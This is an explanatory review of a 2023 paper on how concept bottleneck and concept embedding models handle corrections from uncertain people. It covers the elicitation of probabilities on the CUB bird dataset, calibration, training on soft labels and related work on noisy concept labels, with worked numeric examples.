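# Mateja Jamnik and co-authors on human uncertainty in concept-based AI systems (AIES 2023)

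## The paper, its argument and the models it studies

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* is a research paper about how AI systems that people can correct behave when the person correcting them is unsure. It has nine authors. Seven were at the University of Cambridge: Katherine Collins (the first author), Mateja Jamnik, Adrian Weller, Umang Bhatt, Matthew Barker, Naveen Raman and Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga. The other two were Ilia Sucholutsky at Princeton and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham at Google. The team presented the paper at the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society (AIES) in Montréal in August 2023.

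Concept-based systems classify an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, in two stages. The model first predicts a set of concepts, which are human-readable properties like "striped chest" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from them. Someone who spots a wrong concept can intervene by overwriting it, and the model recomputes the answer. Collins and colleagues found that models trained on yes-or-no concepts perform poorly when the person intervening is unsure, and that training on less certain labels partly fixes this.

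### The argument

The paper's argument starts from a common safety proposal, which is to keep a person in the loop who can overrule an AI system that is too unreliable to decide alone, for instance in a hospital. Concept models suit this plan well because a radiologist can tell the model that there is a fracture without having to edit pixels. But the safeguard depends on the quality of the person's input, and Collins and colleagues point out that researchers had usually tested these models with what the paper calls an oracle, an imaginary user who is always certain and always right.

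Judging by the work they build on, the charge is fair. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) simulated the expert by copying the true concept values from the dataset. Their bird photographs came from CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 images covering 200 species. CUB's attribute labels are noisy, so they cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. Their simulated expert therefore reported what a species usually looks like, whatever the photograph showed. They acknowledged this, calling the bird results "still optimistic". Their other task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, was a little more realistic, since most of the "true" values were one radiologist's readings.

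Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) kept the same arrangement in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* and ran no experiments with people. One of their datasets, the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, marks some findings as uncertain, but they recoded all of those as absent.

Real users make mistakes and hesitate. Sometimes even an expert can't answer from the photograph, for example when the question is about a bird's tail and the tail is out of sight. An example from Chauhan and colleagues shows this problem, although they present it as a success. Their method chooses which concept to ask about, and for one photograph it chose the colour under the tail, which lay in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. These questions are sensible for an oracle, who answers from the species record, but a person with only the photograph would be guessing unless they already recognised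 the bird.

Collins and colleagues conclude that people should be able to state how sure they are, and that models should be able to use this information. They argue that forcing someone to sound certain may be worse than accepting a badly judged probability. The "may" matters because the conclusion depends on people's stated probabilities being informative and on the model responding to them sensibly, and the paper finds problems with both.

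There is also a cheaper remedy, which Koh and colleagues used for birds: leave the model's own prediction alone wherever the body part is not visible. That takes care of the hidden tail. It does nothing for the person who has seen something and is 70% sure what it was. (Neither remedy helps with a person who is sure and wrong.)

### Jamnik's part in it

Mateja Jamnik is Professor of Artificial Intelligence in Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. The paper does not attribute particular ideas to her or to any other author, and its only note on contributions is that Barker, Espinosa Zarlenga and Raman contributed equally. The University of Cambridge's press release, *How sure is sure?*, quotes only Collins and Barker. The argument belongs to all nine authors, and there is little basis for presenting it as Jamnik's personal position.

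Jamnik's individual statements are more general than the joint paper. On her own page, she describes an interest in "human-like computing" and in combining AI reasoning with machine learning to make AI systems more explainable, with applications in personalised medicine and tutoring. In her conference talk *How Can We Make Trustworthy AI?* (Jamnik, 2023), she counted interaction and the inclusion of human domain knowledge among the essentials of trust. In an interview with Starreveld (2025), *Bringing mathematical intuition into AI models*, she wanted human mathematicians to judge which machine-made conjectures are interesting. Both statements treat human input as knowledge that a machine should use. The joint paper adds the possibility that the person providing it is unsure or mistaken.

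Jamnik's closest technical link to the AIES paper is the concept embedding model, one of the two kinds of model it tests. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of model, with Jamnik as last-named author and Weller as another co-author. Dvijotham had co-written the paper by Chauhan and colleagues. Several of the AIES paper's nine co-authors were therefore looking for weaknesses in their own earlier work.

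### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The first, g, maps an input x to a list of predicted concept values ĉ. The second, f, maps those values to the answer ŷ:

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The function f receives only the concepts, not the image, so the concepts form a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues built such a model by taking an ordinary neural network, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and adding a penalty for getting the concepts wrong. Collins and colleagues use "joint" training, which fits f and g together by minimising the error on the answer plus a weight λ times the error on the concepts.

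The restriction can reduce accuracy. With 112 concepts for the birds, Koh and colleagues' joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. The restriction did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays.

An intervention replaces one predicted value, ĉᵢ, with the value a person supplies, and then runs f again. The other concepts stay as g predicted them. This can work very well when an oracle supplies the values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) in the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But an intervention only helps if f has learned to use the concept in the sense the person means. When Koh and colleagues set λ very low on the same task, so that training hardly rewarded accurate concepts, replacing the predictions with the true values made the answers slightly worse.

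In the standard joint model for birds, f received raw scores with no fixed range, so an unsure user's "70%" had no obvious place on that scale. Koh and colleagues translated "yes" and "no" into the 95th and 5th percentiles of the scores seen in training, which they admitted was ad hoc. Collins and colleagues use CBMs that first turn each score into a probability, so that a person's probability can be entered directly. Koh and colleagues had also tried this version, which responded better to interventions but had a higher error before any intervention, at 22.4%.

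Researchers are still working on CBMs. In March 2026 MIT News reported a technique, motivated by medical diagnosis, for converting any computer vision model into one that explains its predictions through concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of benchmarks for CBMs, still records each concept as 0 or 1, and describes one of its two forms of intervention simply as "A user corrects the predicted concept."

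### What the concept embedding model adds

A single number per concept carries little information, and the list of concepts may leave out things the answer depends on. In one face-recognition test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six labelled concepts to distinguish 256 classes. A CBM has to discard everything about the image that those concepts don't capture.

The concept embedding model (CEM) widens the channel. For each concept it computes two vectors from the image, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. What it passes on is a mixture of the two:

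ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) cᵢ⁻

The function f then takes all the mixed vectors together as input. A person intervenes by changing the probability p̂ᵢ. If the model predicted 0.1 for a concept and an expert says that it is present, p̂ᵢ becomes 1, and the mixed vector changes from one tenth cᵢ⁺ and nine tenths cᵢ⁻ to cᵢ⁺ alone. The vectors still come from the image, so they can contain detail that the concept alone lacks.

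CEM training simulates expert interventions by randomly replacing some predicted probabilities with the true labels, so that f learns to respond to corrections. With ordinary labels, these corrections are all 0 or 1. This prepares a CEM for an oracle, but f receives in-between mixtures only from the model's own predictions. If a person enters 0.7, the result is a blend of 70% cᵢ⁺ and 30% cᵢ⁻, and whether f handles it sensibly has to be tested.

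### When the person enters a probability

A soft label gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that a concept is present, while an ordinary label is either yes or no. Collins and colleagues train models on soft labels ("training with uncertainty") and let people supply them when they intervene ("testing with uncertainty"). The labels for the final answer are unchanged. Neither model needs rebuilding, because an intervention already edits a probability.

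A small invented example shows how much the entered number matters. Suppose that a CBM computes the probability of one bird species from two concepts, with a standing for "striped chest" and b for "hooked bill":

P(species) = sigmoid(4a + 2b − 3), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The model predicts a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. A person then looks at the chest and changes a, while b stays put.

| Value of a | 4a + 2b − 3 | P(species) |
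|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the model's prediction) | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1 (certainly striped) | 2 | 88% |
| 0.7 (probably striped) | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.5 (no idea) | 0 | 50% |
| 0 (certainly not striped) | −2 | 12% |

Someone who is 70% sure of the stripes will presumably press yes if the interface offers only yes and no, and the model then returns 88%. If the chest turns out to be plain, the right figure was 12%. Entering 0.7 gives a less extreme 69%, which leaves room for other evidence to change the outcome.

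A person who cannot see the chest at all might well enter 0.5 as a neutral reply. As the row for 0.5 shows, this more than doubles the probability of the species, from 23% to 50%, because an intervention overwrites the model's estimate of 0.2 and discards any evidence behind it. That person would do better to leave the concept alone, so a system that accepts uncertainty also needs some way to tell "I looked, and it could go either way" from "I can't see it".

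If the stripes are there with probability 0.7, averaging the model's results with and without stripes gives 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 65%. Putting 0.7 directly into f gave 69%. The gap arises because f is curved, and a steeper curve can make it much larger. Putting a probability into f is a convenient approximation to reasoning under uncertainty, and its accuracy depends on the f that training produced.

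### Choosing which concept to ask about

A person will rarely check all 112 bird concepts, so results also depend on which ones they are asked about first. Collins and colleagues use two rules for choosing the next concept. Random picks by chance from the concepts not yet asked about. Skyline, adapted from Chauhan and colleagues, tries each remaining concept and picks the one whose correction would most raise the probability of the true answer. Nobody could use Skyline in practice, because it requires the true answer and the person's response in advance, but it gives an estimate of how much a very good choice of questions could achieve.

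The best question to ask depends on what the person can see. Suppose the bird above does belong to the species, and the person would confirm the hooked bill with certainty. Correcting b alone raises the probability from 23% to 45%. If the person would also be certain of the stripes, Skyline selects the chest question first, because that answer alone raises the probability to 88%. If the chest is half hidden and the person would say only 0.4, the chest question yields 40%, so Skyline selects the bill question first.

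Collins and colleagues describe the two rules as bounds on achievable performance, which is slightly too strong. A bad rule could do worse than chance, and Skyline looks only one step ahead. Chauhan and colleagues, who called Skyline an approximate ceiling, found that some concepts it added lowered accuracy even when every reply was correct.

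## Recording how sure people are

A person's uncertainty must be converted to a number before a concept model can use it. Collins and colleagues studied two ways of getting that number. For coarse-grained uncertainty, people rate their confidence on a short verbal scale, and some existing datasets include these ratings. For fine-grained uncertainty, people give a separate probability for each possible value of a concept. Few datasets had anything like this, so Collins and colleagues built an interface and collected the probabilities themselves.

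### Choosing a number for "Probably"

The coarse marks come from CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) introduced the dataset in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* and used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to label its concepts. The concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and beak shape. For each group, a worker ticked the values that applied and marked the answer "Guessing", "Probably" or "Definitely". A fourth mark meant the feature was not visible.

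Collins and colleagues tried several values for "Probably". They entered the chosen value (0.7, for example) for concepts the worker had ticked and one minus that value (0.3) for the others. The choice changed the accuracy after interventions of CEMs trained only on yes-or-no labels, sometimes dramatically.

In the invented bird model from the previous section, a worker's answer of "probably striped" gives a 60% chance of the species if it is read as 0.6, and an 83% chance if it is read as 0.9.

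One way to settle the number is to check how often each kind of answer is right. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared individual workers' answers with the majority answer for the species. The answers matched on about 82% of all image-concept pairs, and on about 84% of the pairs marked "Definitely". Since "Definitely" covers about 55% of the pairs, the less certain answers must have matched about 80% of the time. By this measure, the marks barely separate right answers from wrong ones, though the measure has faults, discussed below.

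The unsure answers are still worth keeping. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from one worker's answers, without the image. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, and accuracy fell to about 25% when the researchers blanked out everything except the "Definitely" answers.

In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) used workers' certainty words directly instead of converting them to numbers. They gave language models a list of the features a CUB worker had seen, with or without the worker's "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and asked for the species from a shortlist of seven to nine. Adding the words raised the macro-F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, averaged over species) of three text-only models by 1.95 to 7.84 percentage points. Two models that also received the photograph gained at most 2.07 points, and in one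 of six settings the score fell slightly.

This is encouraging for interfaces in which people state their doubt in ordinary language, but it is weaker evidence about what the certainty words themselves contribute. When Chatterjee and colleagues shuffled the confidence values among the features, the gain disappeared, but they ran this control on a dataset of scenes with machine-generated scores. On CUB, the workers' stated certainty was almost no help in predicting whether the language model's final answer would be right. The method also leaves the language model to interpret "probably", and nobody can inspect the number it assigns to the word.

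### Which options the doubt covers

A single mark for a whole group of concepts is ambiguous, even when people agree on the number it stands for. Suppose a worker describes a beak as "probably dagger-shaped", where "probably" means 0.7. The worker may be unsure whether the beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it isn't rounded. Collins and colleagues call this narrow uncertainty. Broad uncertainty extends the doubt to every option, including the ones the worker rejected.

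| Beak shape | Yes-or-no label | Narrow doubt | Broad doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagger-shaped | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pointed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |

If a beak can have only one shape, the broad version can't be a coherent set of probabilities. Its values already add up to more than 1 with three options, and each further option adds another 0.3. A concept model allows this because it treats "dagger-shaped" and "rounded" as separate yes-or-no properties.

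Collins and colleagues found that this choice mattered too. Assuming broad doubt could substantially reduce the benefit of interventions, probably because it makes people look much less sure than they were. Most hesitation is more plausibly narrow doubt, but CUB does not record which alternative the worker had in mind, so anyone assuming narrow doubt has to guess it.

### One worker's answer or the species average

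Each CUB label came from a single worker, and Koh and colleagues note that these workers were not bird experts. One might call a belly red where another called it rufous, a reddish brown. Pooling answers should reduce this noise. Collins and colleagues averaged the soft labels of all workers who had labelled birds of the same species. Interventions using these pooled labels led to markedly higher accuracy than interventions using the individual ones.

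The pooling was across photographs of a species, as in Koh and colleagues' majority vote, so its advantage doesn't show that a hospital should ask five radiologists instead of one. Looking up the pooled label for a new photograph requires knowing the species, which is what the model is supposed to find. Saralajew and colleagues similarly point out that in the yes-or-no version of the species labels, each species has its own combination of the 112 concepts, so the full list identifies the species. Some of the advantage of pooling may come from removing noise, but some must come from revealing the species. Separating the two would require several people's answers about the same photograph, which CUB doesn't have.

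### When "uncertain" turns into "absent"

CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection, has an even coarser scale, with each concept labelled positive, negative, unknown or uncertain. Collins and colleagues varied the number that stood for "uncertain" when they intervened. Interventions worked better with every non-zero value they tried than with 0, because 0 makes an uncertain finding indistinguishable from an absent one.

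Koh and colleagues' method of excluding hidden body parts from intervention has the same weakness. According to their appendix, they set the corrected value to 0, which is also the value for an absent feature.

The CheXpert result is narrow. Only 5% of the annotations are marked uncertain, and the mark mixes a radiologist's doubt with errors in extracting labels from written reports. The task also favours the result, because the model had to predict "No Finding", and a scan on which a radiologist suspected something is presumably less likely to deserve that label. A non-zero value may therefore have helped just by recording the suspicion, whether or not it was a good estimate of the probability of a finding. Either way, the result supports not storing "uncertain" as "no".

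### Asking for probabilities directly

With fine-grained elicitation, researchers don't have to guess what "Probably" meant or which options it covered. Collins and colleagues built an interface for it called UElic. Each screen shows a photograph and one group of concepts with all its options. The user selects the options that seem plausible and drags a bar for each to a value between 0 and 100. Unselected options count as 0, so people don't have to enter a number for every possible wing colour.

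They used UElic to make CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, at a base rate of $9 an hour. Each person labelled all 28 concept groups for two photographs, which gives 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 annotations. (The description in the *CUB-S* data repository says one photograph each, but the total fits two.) About half the images were ones that both CBMs and CEMs had got wrong in each of four training runs, so CUB-S is a deliberately hard sample. It is also small, covering at most 178 photographs, which is fewer than the number of species in CUB.

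The answers contain detail that yes-or-no labels leave out. For the colour of a bird's upper parts, people often spread their probability over several options, while for eye colour their bars nearly always added up to about 100. Some people went well over 100 for a group, which is reasonable for a bird with two wing colours but a sign of overconfidence elsewhere. People who labelled the same photograph often disagreed, especially about wing shape and pattern. People also gave substantial probability to concepts that most CBM studies never use. Koh and colleagues had cut CUB's 312 concepts to 112 by dropping those that the majority vote assigned to fewer than ten species, and people cannot report a dropped concept to the model.

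The original CUB form had one advantage, a separate mark for "not visible", which UElic lacks as Collins and colleagues describe it. On their example screen, the user has to answer a question about the pattern on a bird's back from a photograph that doesn't show the back, and is expected to use the bars to express that. Because the bars start at 50, an answer of 50 can mean "it could go either way", "I can't see it", or that the person never touched the bar.

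### How well the numbers matched reality

A probability is only useful if it means roughly what it says. Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right, and Collins and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts a person's answers into bins of similar stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of features that were really present, and averages the gaps:

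ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share present in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose someone gives 20 answers. They say 90% for ten of them, and the feature is present in seven of those cases. They say 60% for the other ten, and it is present in six. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1. A perfectly calibrated person would score 0.

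Most of the CUB-S workers were reasonably well calibrated on this measure, and a few were very poorly calibrated. People gave values that were too low for unlikely features and too high for likely ones. Collins and colleagues suggest that people make both errors to save effort, ignoring options that are merely possible and rounding "very likely" up to 100. The answers fit this explanation, since many were at 0, 100 or the default of 50, which means that people used the fine scale as a coarse one to a fair extent.

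The good average may overstate how well people judge their own certainty, because each concept group has about eleven options on average and most are obviously wrong for any given bird. If the person in the example above had also correctly left 80 more features at 0, such as purple wings on a sparrow, the gap for those answers would be 0 and the ECE would drop from 0.1 to 0.02. Their judgement about the doubtful features would be unchanged. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that correct zeros make the score look better. A calibration error computed only over the options people selected would be more informative for interventions, since those are the cases in which someone has a doubt to report.

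A deeper problem is that Collins and colleagues judged whether a feature was really present using CUB's labels averaged over all birds of the species, while the workers were asked about a particular photograph. Collins and colleagues note that these averages are less noisy than the individual answers, but not definitive. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that species-level labels can mark a striped breast as present when the photograph shows the bird from behind. For their own user study, they chose photographs in which every relevant feature was visible and checked the labels by hand.

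The mismatch goes in the other direction even more often. Saralajew and colleagues found that in 64–65% of the conflicts between the two kinds of label, the worker had reported a feature that the species label denied. This can happen when males and females look different and the majority vote erases the rarer plumage. (It can also happen because the worker was wrong. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker had described the body and tail.)

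Both kinds of conflict would produce the pattern that Collins and colleagues found, even in a person with perfect judgement. Someone who correctly gives 100 to a female's brown wing looks overconfident if most birds of that species in CUB have black ones. Someone who gives 0 to a stripe that isn't in the picture appears to underestimate it. So we can't tell from the CUB-S curve how much people exaggerate how sure they are. Some certainly do, because Collins and colleagues also found plain mistakes when they checked annotations by eye, including confident answers about the shape of a hidden wing.

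The results also provide little evidence about experts. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) found that unpaid citizen scientists with a passion for birds labelled them significantly more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers. But an expert may be right more often and still be just as overconfident. A system for radiologists would need its own measurements of radiologists.

If the errors are as regular as they appear, a designer could correct for them. Collins and colleagues propose learning a correction from a few answers by each user, or training people to judge their own certainty better, but they tested neither. Barker said in the University of Cambridge press release that accounting for human behaviour can make these systems more trustworthy even if people are miscalibrated. That is plausible, but it requires a reference to correct against, and the species average is a poor one.

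### What it costs, and what might replace it

Collins and colleagues acknowledge that people take substantially longer to give probabilities than plain labels. Labelling all 11,788 images in CUB once would take about 5,900 people if each person labelled two. The CUB-S repository includes the time spent on each page, so anyone could calculate the time per answer.

Reusing the interface is harder. The repository contains the processed labels and the raw answers, but in September 2025 its description still listed the UElic code as coming "shortly". In October 2025 Collins and colleagues' project page listed both the interface code and the experiment code as forthcoming, and no later release is known. Other researchers can study the answers, but they would have to rebuild the interface from its description to test whether a different default or a "can't see it" button would improve the answers.

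Researchers can avoid asking people for probabilities by learning from annotators' disagreement instead. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) took texts that several people had labelled, such as restaurant reviews, and used the disagreement to train part of a CBM to predict how ambiguous each concept was. On the reviews, its predictions correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators had answered "unknown", compared with 0.30 for a standard CBM without this training. The method needs several labels per item, and it estimates how people in general would respond, so it doesn't show whether the particular person making an intervention is sure.

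Machines can also write the concept labels. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to attach a guarantee to such labels. GPT-3 lists the features that should identify each class. An object detector then searches each image for these features and gives a confidence score for each one it finds. The method keeps a feature if its score exceeds a threshold, which Li and Huai set using held-out images and a statistical technique called conformal risk control. The resulting CBM reached 75.5% accuracy on CUB, about one point above the better of two earlier methods with machine-written concepts.

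The guarantee keeps three average penalties below chosen limits: one for features that match the image weakly compared with features of other classes, one for leaving parts of the class description uncovered, and one for too little variety. None of these measures whether a feature is in the photograph, and adding a feature to the set, even a false one, can never increase any of them. The guarantee therefore limits how much the filter may leave out, but removing false features depends on the detector's confidence being trustworthy. After filtering, the method records each surviving feature as 1 and everything else as 0, so the model trains on the same kind of label that CUB started with.

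## Training a model to accept unsure corrections

After a person's doubt is expressed as a number, the model still has to use it sensibly. Bird photographs are poorly suited to testing this because nobody knows how unsure each worker really was, so Collins and colleagues started with examples where they could set the level of doubt themselves.

### Counting blurred digits

Jamnik and co-authors built a dataset called UMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example has ten small images, each showing a zero or a one, and the task is to count the ones. The concepts are the digits, so a typical intervention is telling the model that the fourth image is a one.

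An uncertainty level d, from 0 to 1, sets the amount of doubt. Each one gets a random label between 1 − d and 1, and each zero gets a random label between 0 and d. The images are blended to match their labels, so a digit labelled 0.7 becomes a blend of 70% one and 30% zero. The blending doesn't change the correct count.

Suppose that d is 0.4 and seven of the ten digits are ones. The labels of the ones average 0.8 and those of the zeros average 0.2, so together they come to 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.2 on average. A model that simply added the labels would count too few. With ten ones it would get 8, and with none it would get 2, so every count moves toward the middle. (This is only an illustration. A trained network needn't work by adding.)

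At this level the soft labels have lost no information. Every 1 has a label of at least 0.6 and every 0 has a label of at most 0.4, so rounding each label would recover the exact count. The two ranges overlap only when d is above 0.5. When d is 0.6, about one label in six falls on the wrong side of 0.5.

When Collins and colleagues intervened on randomly chosen concepts, CBMs and CEMs trained on labels without uncertainty still lost much of the benefit of intervention, even at low levels of uncertainty. The drop for CEMs was especially sharp at 0.6. The blended images probably explain some of this, because they make it harder for the model to read the digits that nobody has corrected yet.

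The simulated user is also more reliable than a real one. Up to d = 0.5, the simulated user always favors the correct answer and only expresses less confidence in it, whereas a well-calibrated person who says they are 70% sure is wrong three times in ten.

Collins and colleagues also trained models with concept labels for only half of the digits. Interventions then lowered the CBM's accuracy, and uncertainty made the drop larger. A likely reason is that a CBM with five concepts can count ten digits only if its five concept values also carry information about the other five digits, and an intervention erases that information. Training did less to keep this extra information out because Collins and colleagues had cut the weight on concept accuracy to a tenth for this test, without which the CBM could not reach a reasonable accuracy. CEMs also did worse as uncertainty rose, but Collins and colleagues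 judged them the safer choice when concepts are missing.

On chest X-rays from CheXpert, Jamnik and co-authors softened the labels of 13 findings in the same way and had the model predict whether the scan was clear. Simulated uncertainty again made interventions significantly less effective. They applied it equally to all the findings, though a radiologist is presumably less sure about a faint lesion than an obvious fracture.

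### Training on soft labels

The adding rule from the digit example also shows why soft training labels might help. With k ones, the labels add up to k(1 − d) + 5d on average. Anyone who knows d can reverse this:

k = (sum − 5d) / (1 − d)

With d = 0.4 and a sum of 6.2, the formula returns the correct count, 7. A model trained on soft labels can learn a similar correction, but its later users may be more or less hesitant than those labels reflect. The table applies the formula with various assumed values of d, and the true count is 7 in every case.

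| Level of doubt the rule assumes | Count from soft labels (d = 0.4, sum 6.2) | Count from certain labels (sum 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 15 |

A rule that assumes a little doubt works better than one that assumes none, even if the assumed level is wrong. But assuming a great deal of doubt gives an impossible count of 11 ones among ten digits.

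Collins and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained CEMs on UMNIST at various levels of d, intervened on half the concepts, and compared the accuracy. When the test labels had a d of 0.4 or 0.6, CEMs trained at 0.2 or 0.4 did better than CEMs trained on fully certain labels, even when the training and test levels differed. Training on labels that were too soft reduced accuracy. They call the useful range a "sweet spot" and do not explain it. One possible explanation is overcorrection, as in the table. Another is that labels with a high d contain less information about the digits.

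Training on softened labels also restored some of the benefit of interventions for the X-ray data, but training on CheXpert's own "uncertain" marks had hardly any effect, partly because so few labels have them.

The paper presents these results mainly as curves and heatmaps from a few runs: five random starts on UMNIST, three to five on the X-rays, and a single run per seed on CUB because of the compute required. They are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

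UMNIST has another problem as a test of the remedy. A model trained at d = 0.2 has seen blended images as well as soft labels, so it should read blended digits better even before anyone intervenes. Accuracy after intervention combines this improvement with any gain from handling the person's numbers better. Training a model on blended images with hard labels would separate the two.

On CUB, only the labels change and the photographs stay the same, so the comparison is cleaner in this respect. Collins and colleagues trained CEMs on the workers' coarse certainty marks, varying the probability assigned to "Probably" in both training and testing. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against number of interventions. Soft training labels helped the models handle individual workers' answers under broad doubt, the hardest kind of input in that experiment. Results also depended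 on whether the training labels assumed broad or narrow doubt, and a moderate amount worked best for labels pooled by species.

Training on the pooled labels improved results with both pooled interventions and the noisier individual ones. The improvement with individual interventions is more useful in practice. Pooling by species is fair during training because the species is known. A hospital could likewise train a model on the averaged opinions of several radiologists and still let one radiologist make the corrections.

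### When the labels are wrong

Training data contain wrong labels as well as soft labels, which express uncertainty. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping each yes-or-no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it from 74.3% to 4.0%.

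Flipped and soft labels can have the same average. In the digit task, flipping 20% of the labels makes those whose true value is 1 average 0.8, the same as with soft labels at d = 0.4. But each of those soft labels still indicates the correct value, while a flipped label looks the same as a correct one. With flipped labels, the model can only learn the correct values by averaging over many examples, which is hard for a concept that rarely occurs.

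Park and colleagues found that label errors harmed about 23% of the concepts more than average. With 20% of labels flipped, the model predicted these concepts with 66% accuracy and the rest with 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this more vulnerable group.

The collapse to 4.0% depends on how the model was trained. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues trained the two halves of the CBM separately, so f learned from the flipped labels and received g's predictions only at test time. Joint training, which Collins and colleagues use, kept 50.1% accuracy with 40% of labels flipped. However, its concept accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 85.4% for the separately trained model. The joint model still identifies many birds correctly, but its "striped chest" concept has little to do with stripes, which makes the model harder for people to correct.

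Wrong training labels also weaken later interventions. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept in a separately trained model, accuracy was 99.8% with clean training labels but 53.1% when 40% of the labels had been flipped. When they deliberately entered wrong values, models trained on clean labels tolerated a few mistakes, but even slight errors caused pronounced further losses in models trained on noisy labels. Bad corrections may therefore do the most harm where people also label badly.

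Their remedy has two parts. During training they use sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for model weights w whose error stays low even after the worst small nudge ε:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(w + ε)

A solution that survives such nudges should rely less on individual bad labels. At test time, Jamnik and her co-authors first ask the person about the concepts the model is least sure of. With 20% of labels flipped, ten corrections in random order brought accuracy to 62.1%. Using this order instead raised it to 82.0%, and adding the new training method raised it to 85.1%, so most of the gain came from the order of the questions. With 40% flipped, accuracy reached only 12.4% even with both measures.

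All of these corrections are true labels. The concepts the model is uncertain about may well be the ones a person can't identify either, in which case choosing which questions to ask would help less.

Park and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which moves every label slightly away from 0 and 1. This resembles the uniform softening in UMNIST, but without blending the images. Label smoothing did worse than sharpness-aware training at every noise level, with 15.0% accuracy against 26.6% when 30% of labels were flipped. Softening all labels equally doesn't show which ones are likely to be wrong, but a person's stated doubt could, if it is informative.

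*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective instead. Its method, concept preference optimisation, assumes only that the dataset's label is better than the model's guess, not that the label is correct. In each training step, the model makes a random yes-or-no guess based on its predicted probability. If the guess matches the label, the step makes no update. If it doesn't, training moves the prediction toward the label.

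In Penaloza and colleagues' formula, if the model gives the label a probability p, the usual push of 1 − p becomes (1 − p)². A label given 90% gets a push of 0.01 instead of 0.1, while a label given only 10%, as may happen when the label is wrong, still gets 0.81 instead of 0.9. They prove that wrong labels distort the training signal less than under the usual objective, but halving the usual objective would satisfy the same inequality, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does.

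Penaloza and colleagues come close to the concerns of the AIES paper by using the CUB workers' certainty marks to decide how often to flip labels, from 10% for the most certain answers to 40% for the least certain. A jointly trained CBM reached 73.3% accuracy with the usual objective and 79.3% with theirs, while CEMs reached 70.4% and 75.7%. Their approach treats a worker's doubt as a higher risk of a false label, which is reasonable even if the marks on CUB are a weak guide to who was right. These accuracies were measured without interventions, so they do not show how such a model would respond when a user enters an unsure correction such as 0.7.

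### Rehearsing corrections

A model may use corrections poorly even when its labels are perfect, because ordinary CBM training never includes corrections. CEM training includes random ones, but it penalises a wrong answer equally after one correction and after ten, so it does not specifically train the model to improve as it receives more corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, designed the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) to fix this. Jamnik is the last-named author, and Collins and Dvijotham are also among the six. At each training step, the method does the following:

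1. It picks a random starting set of concepts and replaces their predictions with the true labels.
2. It makes several further corrections, one at a time. A component that is trained along with the rest of the model chooses each concept, and learns to do so by imitating Skyline.
3. It compares the answers before and after these further corrections with the truth, and gives the later answer more weight.

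For T further corrections, the error on the answer is:

(error before + γᵀ × error after) / (1 + γᵀ)

With their setting of γ = 1.1, the answer after six corrections gets about 64% of the weight.

Rehearsing corrections during training helped when the corrections were right. Without any interventions, the best IntCEM scored 78.0% on CUB, slightly below the 79.0% of an ordinary CEM. With interventions in random order, it overtook every other model they tested. After enough interventions, it even did better than an ordinary CEM with questions chosen by Skyline, which has access to the right answer in advance. This suggests that training can matter more than the order of questions.

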